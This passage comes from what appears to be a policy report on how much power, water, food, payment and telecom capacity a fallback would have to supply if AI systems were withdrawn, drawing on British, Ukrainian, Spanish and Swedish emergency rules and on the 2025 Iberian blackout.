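| US federal agencies | Restart within 12 hours, then continue for at least 30 days | Maintain essential functions |
| Australian infrastructure operators | 3 months | Maintain critical services while isolated |
| British financial firms | Each firm sets its own | Prevent intolerable harm |

The 12 hours are a deadline for restarting, whereas the 72 hours, 30 days and three months are how long people or organisations must last. The periods should be set so that a fallback starts before supplies run out. Households with three days of supplies can wait 12 hours for a service to restart, but they can't get through a 30-day outage without a fallback.

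None of these periods comes from studying AI. The **fallback period** is the time for which a fallback must hold the minimum service level. For AI, it should last until the AI returns or something else can do its work. How long that takes depends mainly on which AI is unavailable.

The chatbot outages of September 2026 lasted less than four hours, and most users of Fable 5 waited about 18 days to get it back after the June order. The American 30-day period would have covered both, so it is a reasonable starting point for the loss of one provider. But two events are too few to show how long the worst case could last, and a company that had to move its work to a new provider might need more than 30 days.

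Nobody has experience with a loss of all machine learning. Operators might have to wait while engineers found and fixed a flaw common to many systems, or train enough people to replace the AI permanently. Three months could easily be too short. If a planner can't put an end date on the loss, a stock only provides time to prepare, and the fallback must eventually meet all essential demand by itself.

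## How much power, water and food must a fallback supply?

Planners deciding how much a fallback must supply can start from existing emergency minimums. Britain has a target for restarting its electricity grid after a total blackout, water companies promise a number of litres per person, and aid agencies plan food in calories. These minimums are meant for storms, wars and broken equipment. Losing AI would leave power stations, pipes and farms undamaged, so a minimum that is reasonable after a hurricane may be far too low for a fallback.

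### Why a power shortage means disconnecting people

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so power stations must always generate as much as customers are using. If customers use much more than the stations generate, stations disconnect to avoid damage. Each disconnection makes the shortfall worse, so the whole grid can go down within minutes, as nearly happened in Texas in 2021.

A water company short of water can draw on its tanks for a day or two, but a grid operator's batteries usually last for hours, and lowering the voltage slightly cuts demand by only a few per cent. If a fallback can meet only 60% of demand for power, the grid operator has to persuade people to use less or disconnect them. Customers can't tell how the shortage will affect them until somebody decides who will be without power and for how long.

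### Restarting a dead grid

Britain's best-known target covers the worst case, a failure of the whole grid. By 31 December 2026, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs the grid, must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* calls the 60% an interim target, meaning a stage in the recovery. The government didn't set it as a level at which the country could carry on for weeks.

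Most power stations need electricity from outside to start up. NESO therefore pays some that can start by themselves. Each one energises the nearby lines and forms a "power island". Engineers then connect customers to the island one block at a time. Other power stations join as it grows, and engineers then link it to neighbouring islands. If a block draws much more or less power than expected, the island can collapse and engineers have to start again. In NESO's model, this risk is one in 20 for the first block and falls as the island grows.

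Britain has never had a total shutdown, so NESO estimates restart times with that model. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2025/26* (2024) gives an average of 33.7 hours to restore 60% of demand and 97 hours to restore all of it. Full restoration would meet the five-day target, but restoring 60% would take nearly ten hours longer than the 24-hour target allows.

Much of the delay comes from the pause between one block of customers and the next, which the model sets at 25 minutes. The pause depends partly on whether the local network companies can operate their switches remotely or have to send someone to the site. Cutting the pause to 20 minutes would shorten the time to 60% by about 9%, and cutting it to ten minutes would shorten that time by about 33%, from 33.7 hours to roughly 22.6. That is within the target, but it is an average, so some modelled restarts would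 presumably still take more than a day.

All the local network companies have told NESO they are confident they can manage ten minutes, according to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft. Power stations also have to last 72 hours without an outside supply so that they are ready when the grid reaches them. By September 2025, their owners had confirmed this for 60 of the 72 gigawatts under agreement with NESO.

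These are mostly the companies' own assurances, and NESO's judgement has since come into question. Its chief executive resigned in December 2026. The energy minister told Parliament that the grid's safety margin during the summer heatwave may have been below the required level, contrary to NESO's first assessment, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek news report. Outside lawyers found no evidence that executives had told the control room to hide its difficulties. The dispute is about normal operation, not restarting, but it is a reason for somebody other than NESO to test the restart figures.

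Two real blackouts were short enough to offer some reassurance. South Australia's statewide blackout in 2016 lasted around eight hours and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal around 16, according to AEMC (2025), the body that makes Australia's electricity market rules. Under AEMC's *System restart standard* (2025), Australia will aim from July 2027 to have enough generation and transmission running within eight hours to supply half of average demand. This target isn't directly comparable with the British rule, though it looks much stricter, because Britain counts customers reconnected and measures them against the next day's forecast peak, which is higher than average demand.

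A restart without AI needs control engineers who know the local plans, crews who can reach the switches, and phones that work when the public networks don't. NESO is buying a computer tool that will recommend routes for re-energising the grid, and expects it to matter more as the number of local plans grows. The tool could become hard to do without, whether or not it uses machine learning. NESO plans to prioritise using the tool in its annual restart training, but would be wise to run some of the exercises with it switched off.

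The restart standard allows everyone to be without power at first and two fifths of demand to be unmet after a day. Neither shortfall should be acceptable if operators lose AI but keep the grid running. The standard would apply only if the loss of AI, or a mishandled attempt to work without it, brought the grid down.

### Sharing out a shortage

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) sets out how Britain would ration electricity during a shortage that lasts for days. Each local network company divides its customers into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and disconnects them in turn for three hours at a time. If the shortage affects only the morning and evening peaks, the companies disconnect the blocks in alphabetical order and begin the next emergency with the block after the last one they cut. If the shortage lasts around the clock, they concentrate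 each block's cuts in three days of the week.

Some sites keep their power throughout. The code sorts them into four tiers:

| Tier | Who keeps their power | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sites that the energy system itself needs | Power stations, gas compressors |
| 1 | Sites where a cut would soon endanger lives | Hospitals with emergency departments |
| 2 | Sites whose loss would seriously harm health, essential services or security | Waterworks, fire control rooms, vital data centres, major food factories |
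| 3 | Factories that a cut would badly damage | Glass and steel works |

A site generally can't join the list if it could run on its own generator. A listed site must also cut its power use to what its critical function needs, so a protected hospital is supposed to switch off whatever its patients can do without. National Grid tells people who depend on medical equipment that households get no exemption, even if they are on the register of customers who need extra help.

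A longer list of protected sites means longer cuts for everyone else:

hours without power per day = 24 × cut ÷ (1 − protected share)

Eighteen blocks of 5% each make up 90% of demand, which leaves about 10% for protected sites. The table compares that with a list of protected sites three times as long.

| Share of demand cut | Hours off per day if 10% is protected | Hours off per day if 30% is protected |
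|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 10.7 | 13.7 |

These are averages for an unprotected customer, and they assume that protected sites keep using their normal amount. A planner can also start from the longest daily outage customers can tolerate and work out the supply needed. If 10% of demand is protected and nobody else should lose power for more than three hours a day, the operator can cut only about 11% of demand, so the fallback has to supply 89%. If six hours a day is tolerable, it has to supply 78%. A fallback at 60% would leave the average household without power for nearly 11 hours a day. People can live like that for a while, but having 60% of the normal power supply does not mean the country can work at 60% of its normal level.

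The rota doesn't need AI. A printed table of letters gives the order of the blocks for a round-the-clock shortage, and the decisions follow a fixed timetable. By 2 p.m. NESO advises the government how much to cut over the 24 hours from half past midnight, the government confirms the plan by 3 p.m., and the network companies have their instructions by 5:30 p.m.

Operators need a demand forecast to choose how much to cut, and AI may produce that forecast. In the invented example of an operator with 60,000 megawatts of demand, losing the AI forecast raised the typical error by 1,200 megawatts. Cutting one extra block of about 3,000 megawatts would more than cover that increase, but each unprotected customer would be without power for about 80 more minutes a day.

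Timing is a bigger problem because the code isn't meant for sudden shortfalls. Even the quicker version that the industry can run without emergency powers needs at least eight hours' warning. If a control system failed at 5 p.m. on a winter evening, operators would have to disconnect whatever they could reach, as they did in Texas. Standby power stations have to cover the hours before the code can take effect.

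### Ukraine's long list of exceptions

Ukraine has been rationing electricity because of Russian missile and drone attacks on its power system. Regional companies publish hourly schedules of cuts, and the grid operator orders further emergency cuts when needed to prevent a general blackout. At one point, up to half of Kyiv's consumers had no power, according to Ukraine's energy ministry.

Ukraine also had lists of critical sites that were exempt from the schedules. In December 2025 the government gave regional authorities two days to review the lists and promised households the power this freed, according to UNN's *Regional Military Administrations must review the actual lists of critical infrastructure facilities*. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2025) reported that the review could release at least 800 megawatts. The review removed sites with less than 100 kilowatts of capacity, sites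 that shared a connection with many other consumers, and auxiliary users that weren't critical themselves.

The prime minister later put the amount released at 911 megawatts, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Svyrydenko*. Households had lost power partly because this electricity was reserved for users that didn't need protection from outages. If a home uses 500 watts on average, 911 megawatts is enough for about 1.8 million homes at a time.

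Ukraine's government announced another review of power rationing in February 2026. NV's *Government to further revise power rationing to ease restrictions on households* quotes the energy minister as saying that hospitals, water utilities and social services would keep absolute priority, while other institutions would gradually move to generators. Ukraine therefore has an order of priority but no fixed minimum for households, which get the remaining power.

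Shared connections are a difficulty in both countries. If a clinic and 2,000 flats are on the same circuit, sparing the clinic from a power cut means sparing the flats too. Under the British code, a site normally qualifies for protection only if it has its own line or if few other customers would benefit, and unsuccessful applicants are told to pay for a line or buy a generator. The rule is strict, but it lets Britain decide which sites to protect before an emergency, whereas Ukraine had to decide during a war.

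A planner preparing for the loss of AI could copy these rules almost unchanged. But Ukraine's shortages are a poor guide to how much power would be missing, because a grid that loses AI still has all its power stations.

### How many litres?

British water companies must provide water in another way when the pipes fail. This duty comes from a 2022 government direction, amended in 2024, which the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Security and Emergencies* calls the principal general direction to the industry. Anglian Water, which serves the east of England, tells customers it will provide another supply within 24 hours, with at least 10 litres per person per day, rising to at least 20 if the problem lasts more than 120 hours.

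The Sphere Handbook, humanitarian organisations' shared standards for refugee camps and disasters, gives a minimum of 15 litres of water per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. It says this minimum should vary with the situation. In a severe drought, 7.5 litres may be enough for a short time, while in a city in a middle-income country the acceptable minimum may be 50.

Southern Water gives average use in its part of England as 127 litres per person per day. The other amounts look very small beside it:

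| Litres per person per day | Where the figure comes from | Share of 127 litres |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3 | Drinking water alone, in UK Government advice to households | About 2% |
| 10 | Anglian Water, first five days | 8% |
| 15 | Sphere minimum | 12% |
| 20 | Anglian Water, after five days | 16% |
| 50 | Sphere, for a city in a middle-income country | 39% |

The British promise is below Sphere's minimum for the first five days and above it afterwards. That order makes some sense, because people can put off laundry and eat food that needs no cooking for a few days, but poor hygiene becomes more dangerous the longer it goes on.

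Water companies deliver these amounts by tanker, street tank and bottle. A company supplying 100,000 people from 30,000-litre tankers would need 34 loads a day at 10 litres a person, and 67 at 20 litres. Normal use would take 424 loads, so tankers can deliver enough water for a city's people to survive but can't replace the piped supply.

Supplying water from tankers and street tanks takes trained people, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on Alternative Supply Operations* (2026). Staff who handle the equipment should hold a hygiene card. They have to disinfect the tankers and check the chlorine. When they pump water into the mains, they also have to get an accredited sampler to test it at the start and every 48 hours. Tanks in the street should carry a notice telling people to boil the water, because a customer's own bucket may be dirty. Staff can do all of this by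 hand, and the Inspectorate expects companies to practise it.

Companies can also borrow equipment from each other, but not if they have all lost the same AI model and need tankers at the same time. The Inspectorate already tells companies not to rely on mutual aid to fill gaps in their own planning.

### Water under pressure

Even 20 litres delivered in bottles would not replace most of what a water system does. Two flushes of a six-litre toilet would use more than a 10-litre ration. People can flush with stored rainwater, as the government advises, but few flats have a rain barrel. Sewers need a regular flow to carry waste away. Hospitals need running water for cleaning and sterilising, and fire crews need hydrants. A crew drawing 2,000 litres a minute would use the emergency ration of those 100,000 people in a little over eight hours.

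These uses need pressure in the pipes, and a company can lose pressure while it still has plenty of water. In the cold spell of 2022, pipes in England froze and then burst in the thaw. Leaks drained the stores, and in some cases customers used water faster than companies could replace it, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate (2023). Low pressure can also let dirt into the pipes, which is one reason companies tell people to boil their water afterwards.

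Without AI, a fixed-rule controller or a manual crew should still be able to keep the pressure up. If the invented town that can pump only 60% of its normal supply shared the cut equally, each person would still get about 76 litres a day, five times the Sphere minimum. To keep pressure from falling at the far ends of the network, the town would have to stop people watering gardens and filling pools.

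So a planner for the loss of AI should set the minimum as safe water at enough pressure everywhere, including at hydrants and on the top floors of hospitals. The 10 litres per person are for streets where that supply fails. A company that planned only to deliver the 10 litres could claim to have met an official minimum even if its pumps were idle because it lacked trained operators.

### From calories to food on a shelf

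Aid agencies commonly plan for 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. This is an average for a population that includes small children as well as adults, so a builder needs more and a toddler less. The Sphere Handbook also sets requirements for protein, fat, vitamins and minerals, because people who eat enough calories can still become ill without these nutrients.

A kilogram of dry grain has about 3,500 kilocalories, so a person who needs 2,100 kilocalories a day needs 0.6 kilograms of grain. A million people need only 600 tonnes a day, or 24 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. Somebody must still mill the grain, bake the bread and get it to people.

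Some countries hold food reserves in case of a failed harvest, a war or a break in imports. In 2018 Finland's government decided to keep enough grain for at least six months of normal human consumption. Switzerland requires companies to hold stocks of staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil, which cover about three to four months of normal demand.

A reserve covering six months of normal grain consumption is less than six months of food, because people normally eat other things as well. If a person eats 80 kilograms of grain a year, a six-month reserve holds 40 kilograms per person. That would last only about 67 days if grain had to provide all 2,100 kilocalories a day. The Finnish target makes good sense if farms and shops still provide the rest of the diet.

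Losing AI wouldn't destroy a harvest or close a port, so the stocks would probably be there. The trouble would come between the warehouse and the kitchen. Take an invented region with three days of food in its shops and 30 days in its warehouses. Its dispatchers lose their planning software, and without it they can send out only half the usual deliveries. By the stock formula, what happens to the shops depends on how people behave:

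| What customers buy, compared with normal | Days until the shops are empty |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 2 |
| The usual amount | 6 |
| 70% of the usual amount | 15 |

In the first row, the shelves are empty after two days, although the warehouses hold about 29 days of food. Limiting purchases could help this region more than a larger reserve would, and shops can do this without software. Repeating last week's orders would also help until the dispatchers catch up, except at warehouses where only robots can reach the food.

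Refrigeration can fail even sooner. Food-safety agencies usually advise that a closed household fridge keeps food safe for about four hours without power. A British rota cut lasts three hours, but the code warns that at higher levels of rationing some blocks may get their power back up to an hour late, which would reach that limit. Cold warehouses stay cold for longer if workers keep the doors shut, but this also stops deliveries. The only food sites that the code names for protection are major locations for essential food manufacture. A cold store or supermarket without a generator would lose power in rotation unless it successfully argued for an exception.

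### How badly could farming suffer?

Farm output after a collapse of industry gives a rough worst case for food supply. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat if the world lost electricity and could no longer make fertiliser, pesticides or fuel for farm machinery. Yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, while farmers rationed existing stocks, and by 35% to 48% once those ran out. Places that use the most fertiliser and machinery would lose the most, up to about 75%.

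These estimates come from a statistical model that relates yields to farm inputs. Nobody has observed such a loss. Farmers might adapt better than the model allows for, or civil disorder might make the losses larger.

The study describes a far greater loss than losing AI alone, which would leave the fertiliser plants and tractors in place. A farmer without an AI forecast of crop disease might spray too much or too late. To cause a fall close to 35%, the loss of AI would have to stop the fertiliser factories or the fuel supply for a whole growing season. A planner worried about this should check whether those factories rely on AI before buying more grain.

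### Which minimums carry over to AI

The parts of existing emergency plans that apply best to a loss of AI are the rules about who is supplied first. Hospitals need power and water whatever caused the shortage, and priorities are hard to settle during an emergency. The amounts in those plans apply much less well, because planners chose them for places where equipment was broken or supplies had run out. They are the minimum needed to keep people alive. When the plant is intact, the limit is how many people can run it and for how many shifts, so planners should set a target above that minimum and count the staff needed to meet it.

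The low numbers are cheap to meet, and a company may reasonably refuse to keep a full manual workforce for an event that may never happen. But supplying 10 litres of water per person takes mostly tanker drivers, and paying for them does little to provide the people who know the pumps, who are needed to keep a water network working.

| Function | Existing minimum | Period | Main limit | Use after a withdrawal of AI |
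|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, after a blackout | 60% of demand in each region, then all of it | Within 24 hours, then within five days | Britain has never had to do it | Only if the grid goes down |
| Power, in a long shortage | No fixed amount, but shared three-hour cuts and protected sites | Until supply recovers | Needs at least eight hours' warning | The rules carry over well |
| Water, British promise | 10 litres per person per day, then 20 | First five days, then until repair | No pressure for toilets, hospitals or hydrants | For places where manual pumping fails |
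| Water, Sphere | 15 litres per person per day | While the emergency lasts | Too little for a city with flush toilets | A floor for survival |
| Food, daily need | 2,100 kilocalories per person | Every day | Doesn't cover delivery | A floor for survival |
| Food, Finnish grain reserve | Normal human consumption of grain | Six months | Needs mills, bakeries and lorries | Buys time if farms or imports also fail |

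## How much payment and communication capacity must a fallback supply?

In much of Europe people mostly pay by card over a data network, so they may be unable to buy food when the network is down. For payments and communications, authorities set minimums such as the amount people can spend during an outage, the deadline for restarting the main payment systems, and the hours that phone masts must run on batteries. They rarely express these minimums as a share of normal capacity. Like the minimums for power, water and food, nearly all of them come from plans for emergencies other than a loss of AI.

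### The steps of a card payment

A card payment involves the customer, the shop, the company that handles the shop's card payments (the acquirer) and the bank that issued the card (the issuer). No money moves between the banks while the customer is at the till. It moves later, at the end of three steps:

| Step | What happens | Can it wait? | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The issuer checks the card and the account, then approves or refuses the payment | No, because the customer is waiting | The card's own chip, up to a limit |
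| Clearing | The companies exchange records and work out who owes what | Usually for some days | Records that the shop stores and sends later |
| Settlement | The money moves between them | For some days if the sums are small | A promise to pay later |

Cash replaces all three steps, because handing over a note completes the payment. AI fraud screening is part of authorisation, the only step that can't be delayed.

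### The Iberian blackout

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Half the peninsula had electricity again by late evening, but some areas waited about 22 hours. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a European Central Bank article, collects estimates of the effect on spending in Spain. Card spending in shops fell by 41–42% in the affected areas. Online spending fell by about 54% nationally, and total consumption by about 34%.

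The 42% fall in card spending is for the whole day, including the morning, when cards still worked. The fall was steeper after the power failed and most terminals stopped working. If people normally did 40% of the day's card spending before that time (a share assumed for illustration), spending after it fell by 70%.

Banknotes still worked, but many cash machines didn't, so people had to use the notes they already had. In an earlier survey, 39% of Spaniards said they kept some cash at home as a precaution. In the days after the power cut, withdrawals in the affected areas were about 41% higher than Faella and Zamora-Pérez's model predicted, probably because people were replacing what they had spent and adding to their reserves. Withdrawals also jumped in the Balearic and Canary Islands, which never lost power.

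Some purchases were impossible even with cash. Most petrol stations stopped selling fuel for several hours because their pumps, like their payment systems, needed electricity, according to *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente*, a report by Spain's markets and competition regulator, the CNMC.

### Cards that work offline

Sweden uses little cash, so its central bank, the Riksbank, has concentrated on making cards work without a connection. Its offline card scheme came into force on 1 July 2026 and covers food, medicine and fuel at staffed petrol stations, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The scheme is meant to handle disruptions of up to seven days.

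In an offline card payment, the customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the chip authorises the purchase without contacting the bank. The terminal stores the payment until the connection returns, then sends it to the acquirer for clearing and settlement. The acquirer pays the shop. The issuer then takes the money from the customer's account and pays the acquirer, as the Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains.

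The chip can't check offline whether the account has any money, so somebody has to bear the risk that it doesn't. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out how the parties agreed to share and limit that risk. The card networks would let shops accept at least SEK 2,000 per purchase at the issuer's risk, close to the €200 limit in several other countries. Each card also has a limit on total offline spending, which should cover at least a week of a household's essentials and resets at the card's next online payment.

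The scheme leaves some people out. Contactless payments don't work offline, so a customer who carries only a phone or has forgotten the PIN can't pay. Banks don't have to give offline cards to customers they wouldn't allow to overdraw. Most of these customers are under 18, but the rule could also exclude adults with very little money.

Iceland's central bank introduced a similar scheme on the same date, with a limit of at least 50,000 krónur per card, according to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026). Holders of older cards must make a payment with their PIN to activate offline payments. Denmark and Norway already had similar arrangements or expected them soon, according to NoCash's *Sweden’s Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* (2025). Sweden is also studying an offline version of Swish, its main phone payment service.

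The Swedish scheme probably wouldn't start automatically if a bank lost only its AI. Terminals may use the chip only after they try and fail to connect to the bank, and a bank without fraud screening would still be connected.

If the bank's regulator allowed small payments without screening, the bank could apply the offline limits itself instead of relying on the card's chip, and approve food, medicine and fuel purchases of up to SEK 2,000. This should be safer because the bank could still check the customer's balance and whether anyone had reported the card stolen.

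### Cash at home

Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest that households keep about €70 to €100 in cash per person, or enough for about 72 hours of essentials, according to Faella and Zamora-Pérez. The Riksbank also wants households to hold cards from different networks, and in 2025 it backed proposals to require supermarkets and healthcare providers to accept cash, Payment Expert (2026) reported. Without such a requirement, shops could refuse the cash that households had set aside.

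Just before the first anniversary of the blackout, Spain's central bank advised households to keep a cash reserve (GPA, *Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve*, 2026). Portugal's central bank recommends notes and coins of various denominations, according to The Portugal Post (2026). Small notes help because a shop that can't get change from its bank may soon have to turn away customers who have only large notes.

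People need to withdraw this money before a crisis. In the month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the net supply of new banknotes in five nearby euro countries was about 36% higher than Faella and Zamora-Pérez estimate it would have been without the war. Several of those countries rely heavily on digital payments. A plan to hand out cash after card payments fail would have to meet a similar surge in demand, possibly while many cash machines are out of order.

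### Ireland without its main banks

Ireland went without most of its banking system for much longer, when a staff dispute closed the country's main banks from 1 May to 17 November 1970. People kept writing cheques to each other, although the banks couldn't clear them. A shopkeeper who accepted a cheque might use it to pay a supplier, who might pass it on again. Most trade continued, even though cheques went unsettled for more than six months.

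This worked because shopkeepers and publicans knew many of their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were likely to be good, so they could authorise payments in place of the banks. Customers already had chequebooks, cash continued to circulate, and some smaller banks stayed open. People also expected the main banks to reopen and honour the cheques, as they had after a shorter closure in 1966.

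A village shop might still offer credit this way, but a city supermarket or an online shop could not, because its staff know almost nothing about their customers' finances. Few people now carry a chequebook either. Offline cards replace the shopkeeper's judgement with a fixed limit, so they work for strangers, but the limit can't be raised for a customer known to be honest.

The Irish also had no reason to doubt the banks' records. If a bank withdrew an AI system because it might have altered customers' accounts, people would be much less willing to accept a promise that the bank would settle later. In June 2015, Greeks who feared for their banks wanted cash instead. The net supply of new banknotes reached almost €5 billion that month, and the government then closed the banks and limited withdrawals.

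### How long can banks wait to be paid?

The international standard for major payment systems allows far less delay than Ireland had. Central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012 that these systems should be able to restart their critical computers within two hours of a disruption and should complete settlement by the end of the same day even in extreme circumstances.

The deadlines are strict because the sums are large. Suppose one bank's debt to another grows by €50 million a day, and settlement stops for five days. The second bank has then involuntarily lent the first €250 million. If the first bank fails before it pays, the second could fail too. In Ireland, the same kind of risk was spread over thousands of people who each held a few cheques.

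A manual fallback for settlement might therefore need to handle only the few payments that carry almost all the money. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a system's 100,000 daily payments carried 90% of the value. Staff who entered only those 1,000 would settle 1% of the usual number of payments but 90% of the usual value. The other payments could wait, as long as none of them were wages.

Two hours is a sensible target for restarting a broken machine. But if an AI system has been writing wrong amounts into the records, just finding the errors may take longer than that, and restarting on time could spread them to other banks.

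### A town pays for 72 hours

An invented example can help show which of these limits people would reach first. In a town of 10,000 adults, the shops lose their data connection for 72 hours but still have electricity. Each adult needs €15 a day to buy food, medicine and fuel for themselves and any children, so the town needs €450,000 over the three days. The cash machines do not work. Four in ten adults have €75 at home, and eight in ten have a card with an offline limit of €150 and know its PIN.

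| Limit | Time until the town reaches it |
|---|---|
| All the cash in people's homes, if they shared it and used nothing else | 2 days |
| The terminals' storage for offline payments, as in Sweden | 7 days |
| The offline limit on each card | 10 days |

Cash alone runs out first, before the 72 hours are over. Communications become the next constraint after seven days, when the terminals need a connection to send their stored payments. The card limit, which protects the banks against fraud and unpaid bills, lasts longest. More cautious banks could reverse that order by setting a lower limit. A €30 limit would be used up after two days, and any limit below €45 would run out within the 72 hours.

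If every cardholder paid by card throughout, offline sales would come to €360,000. If the banks never recovered 2% of that, they would lose €7,200. They could lose at most €1.2 million, if every cardholder spent up to the limit and none had the money. A limit of €45 would reduce that maximum to €360,000, but customers would have no offline card spending left if the connection came back a day late.

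Some people couldn't buy anything on the first morning, even though cash and cards together could pay for more than three times what the town needs. If people with cards are as likely to keep cash as people without them, 1,200 adults have neither. They need €54,000 in total. The 3,200 adults who have both hold €240,000 in cash, which they could lend to anyone they know who needs it. The town could also issue vouchers and repay the shops later.

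Shops that accept offline cards are also lending money. A shop that sells €10,000 of groceries a day this way is owed €70,000 after a week, and it may need that money to restock. Wages and suppliers' bills are normally paid by bank transfer, which offline cards don't replace.

If the electricity also failed, the terminals would stop when their batteries ran out. The 6,000 adults without cash could then not pay, however high their card limits were.

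### Four uses of a network

People can pay with offline cards without a phone network, but they need one to call an ambulance. It makes sense to set the minimum for communications separately for four uses, because some need very little capacity and others can wait.

**Emergency calls** need to get through every time. During the blackout in Portugal, callers had great difficulty reaching the emergency number, 112, from landlines but could still reach it wherever at least one mobile network was working, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). In May 2025, emergency call centres failed in many Spanish regions. Spain now plans to require the telecom operators serving them to provide alternative routes, for instance by connecting a centre through both fixed and mobile networks.

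**Operators' own communication links** come next, because other services can't recover without them. The CNMC found that the power cut damaged telecoms, and that poor communications between electricity companies then made power harder to restore. The same failure disrupted control centres and electronic payments in shops.

Public broadcasting can reach everyone at once, and extra listeners don't slow it down. The CNMC recommends a digital radio system that can send warnings to compatible sets, even those on standby, without the internet or a mobile network. Battery-powered sets would also work through a power cut. Broadcasting is one-way, so people can hear where to collect water but can't use it to request a delivery.

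**General internet access** can shrink the most. For example, a phone mast that carries 100 megabits a second can stream 20 films at 5 megabits a second each, or carry 1,000 voice calls at 0.1. At 10% of that capacity, it can carry two films or 100 calls. A network at 10% could therefore meet much of the essential demand, but only if the operator can give calls priority over films.

Several countries give some users priority on phone networks. The United States does this for emergency workers, officials and key infrastructure staff when landlines or mobile networks are congested, and Britain has a scheme for emergency responders' mobile phones. Spain's draft rules provide for protocols that prioritise certain kinds of traffic in a crisis, according to CNMC (2026). Priority helps when a working mast is overloaded, but it can't restore one that has lost power.

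### How long should a phone mast last?

In response to the blackout, Spain plans to require batteries to maintain mobile coverage. *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), a government press release, gives the planned number of hours. In 2020, California set a much longer period for areas at high risk of wildfire.

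| Place | What has to keep running | Hours without mains power |
|---|---|---|
| Spain (planned) | Mobile coverage for 50% of the population in the first year, 65% in the second and 75% in the third | 4 |
| Spain (planned) | Sites whose failure could affect several regions | 12 |
| Spain (planned) | Control centres and other sites whose failure could affect the whole country | 24 |
| California | Mobile networks in areas at high risk of wildfire | 72 |

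The Spanish rules were not yet in force in late October 2026. The cabinet was due to approve them by November, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026).

Four hours of battery power would not have covered the blackout that prompted the rules. Mainland Portugal had no electricity for nearly ten hours, and some people there had no phone or internet service for several, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Network incidents affected 14.6 million Portuguese subscribers during 2025, largely because of the blackout, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026). Portugal has fewer than 11 million people, so the total must include many of them more than once, perhaps for a phone and a broadband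 line.

A target based on population also encourages operators to put the batteries in cities, where each mast serves more people. The CNMC warns that rural areas could go without backup, even though they have more weather-related power cuts and fewer alternative connections. It suggests a separate rural target.

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de Real Decreto* (2025) puts the cost to companies at €51 million to €73 million. El Español reports that the companies expect to pay up to €300 million. Even that is only about €8 for each person whose coverage the batteries would maintain, so the hours of battery backup look short given the low cost per person. But doubling the hours would cost more, and many masts have limited room for heavier batteries.

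If operators lost AI while the electricity stayed on, this backup power would not help, but the priority rules would, because they determine whose calls get through when capacity falls.

National roaming, which lets customers use another operator's network when their own fails, might help too. The CNMC notes that Sweden needed more than two years to prepare it. If all the operators had lost the same model, they would instead need fixed settings for every mast and enough engineers to load them.

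## Must a fallback replace AI fully or only sustain survival?

A fallback protects the people who rely on a service after its AI has gone, and it makes those in charge more willing to withdraw the AI. A water company whose only fallback was delivering 10 litres per person by tanker could keep its customers alive, but its managers would hesitate to switch off an AI system they only suspected was unsafe.

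The three main answers to how much a fallback should deliver are nearly everything the AI delivered, a defined minimum, and different amounts for different functions.

### The case for near-full replacement

The argument has four steps:

1. People control an AI system only if they can afford to withdraw it.
2. The less a fallback delivers, the more a withdrawal costs.
3. Warnings often come while the evidence is still weak, and people rarely pay a high price on weak evidence.
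4. People with a poor fallback will therefore keep using AI that they suspect is dangerous, and whoever runs it can exploit their dependence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that dependence can make stopping AI very disruptive even when it is technically possible, and that tested fallbacks and retained expertise reduce the disruption. It doesn't conclude that a fallback must match the AI. That conclusion depends heavily on the claim that warnings will rest on weak evidence, because people would accept a much worse fallback if every warning came with proof.

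### Perez's defined minimum

Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a legal duty to the people they serve to keep essential services running when AI is interrupted. They would have to provide only a defined minimum, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, rather than restore normal service. Each sector would have its own rules, because an interruption harms some sectors more than others. He also wants regulators to have their own fallback plan, so that they can work without the systems they may order stopped.

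The case for a minimum rests on three premises:

1. In an emergency, a company owes the public protection from serious harm, not normal service.
2. People can give up output above essential demand without serious harm.
3. Capacity above that level costs money that could do more good elsewhere.

Olson's account of food in wartime Britain supports the claim about essential demand. NATS thought it would need 200 extra staff, which shows how expensive extra capacity can be. The claim about what companies owe is a moral judgement that a patient might reject if a hospital postponed their operation for a year.

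Perez's examples also set very different standards. A hospital could triage patients, or sort them by urgency, while treating few of them. Maintaining water supplies could mean anything from tanks in the street to normal pressure in every pipe. He gives no amounts, so the people who write each sector's rules would have to settle much of the disagreement.

### Tiers

A planner can instead require fuller capacity only where harm builds quickly:

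1. The loss of some functions does serious harm within minutes, and the loss of others takes months to do so.
2. No country has enough money or trained people to duplicate everything.
3. Where harm builds slowly, people have time to expand a small fallback after the AI has gone.

An ambulance control room might then have to keep 90% of its capacity, while a university's admissions office could start with 10%.

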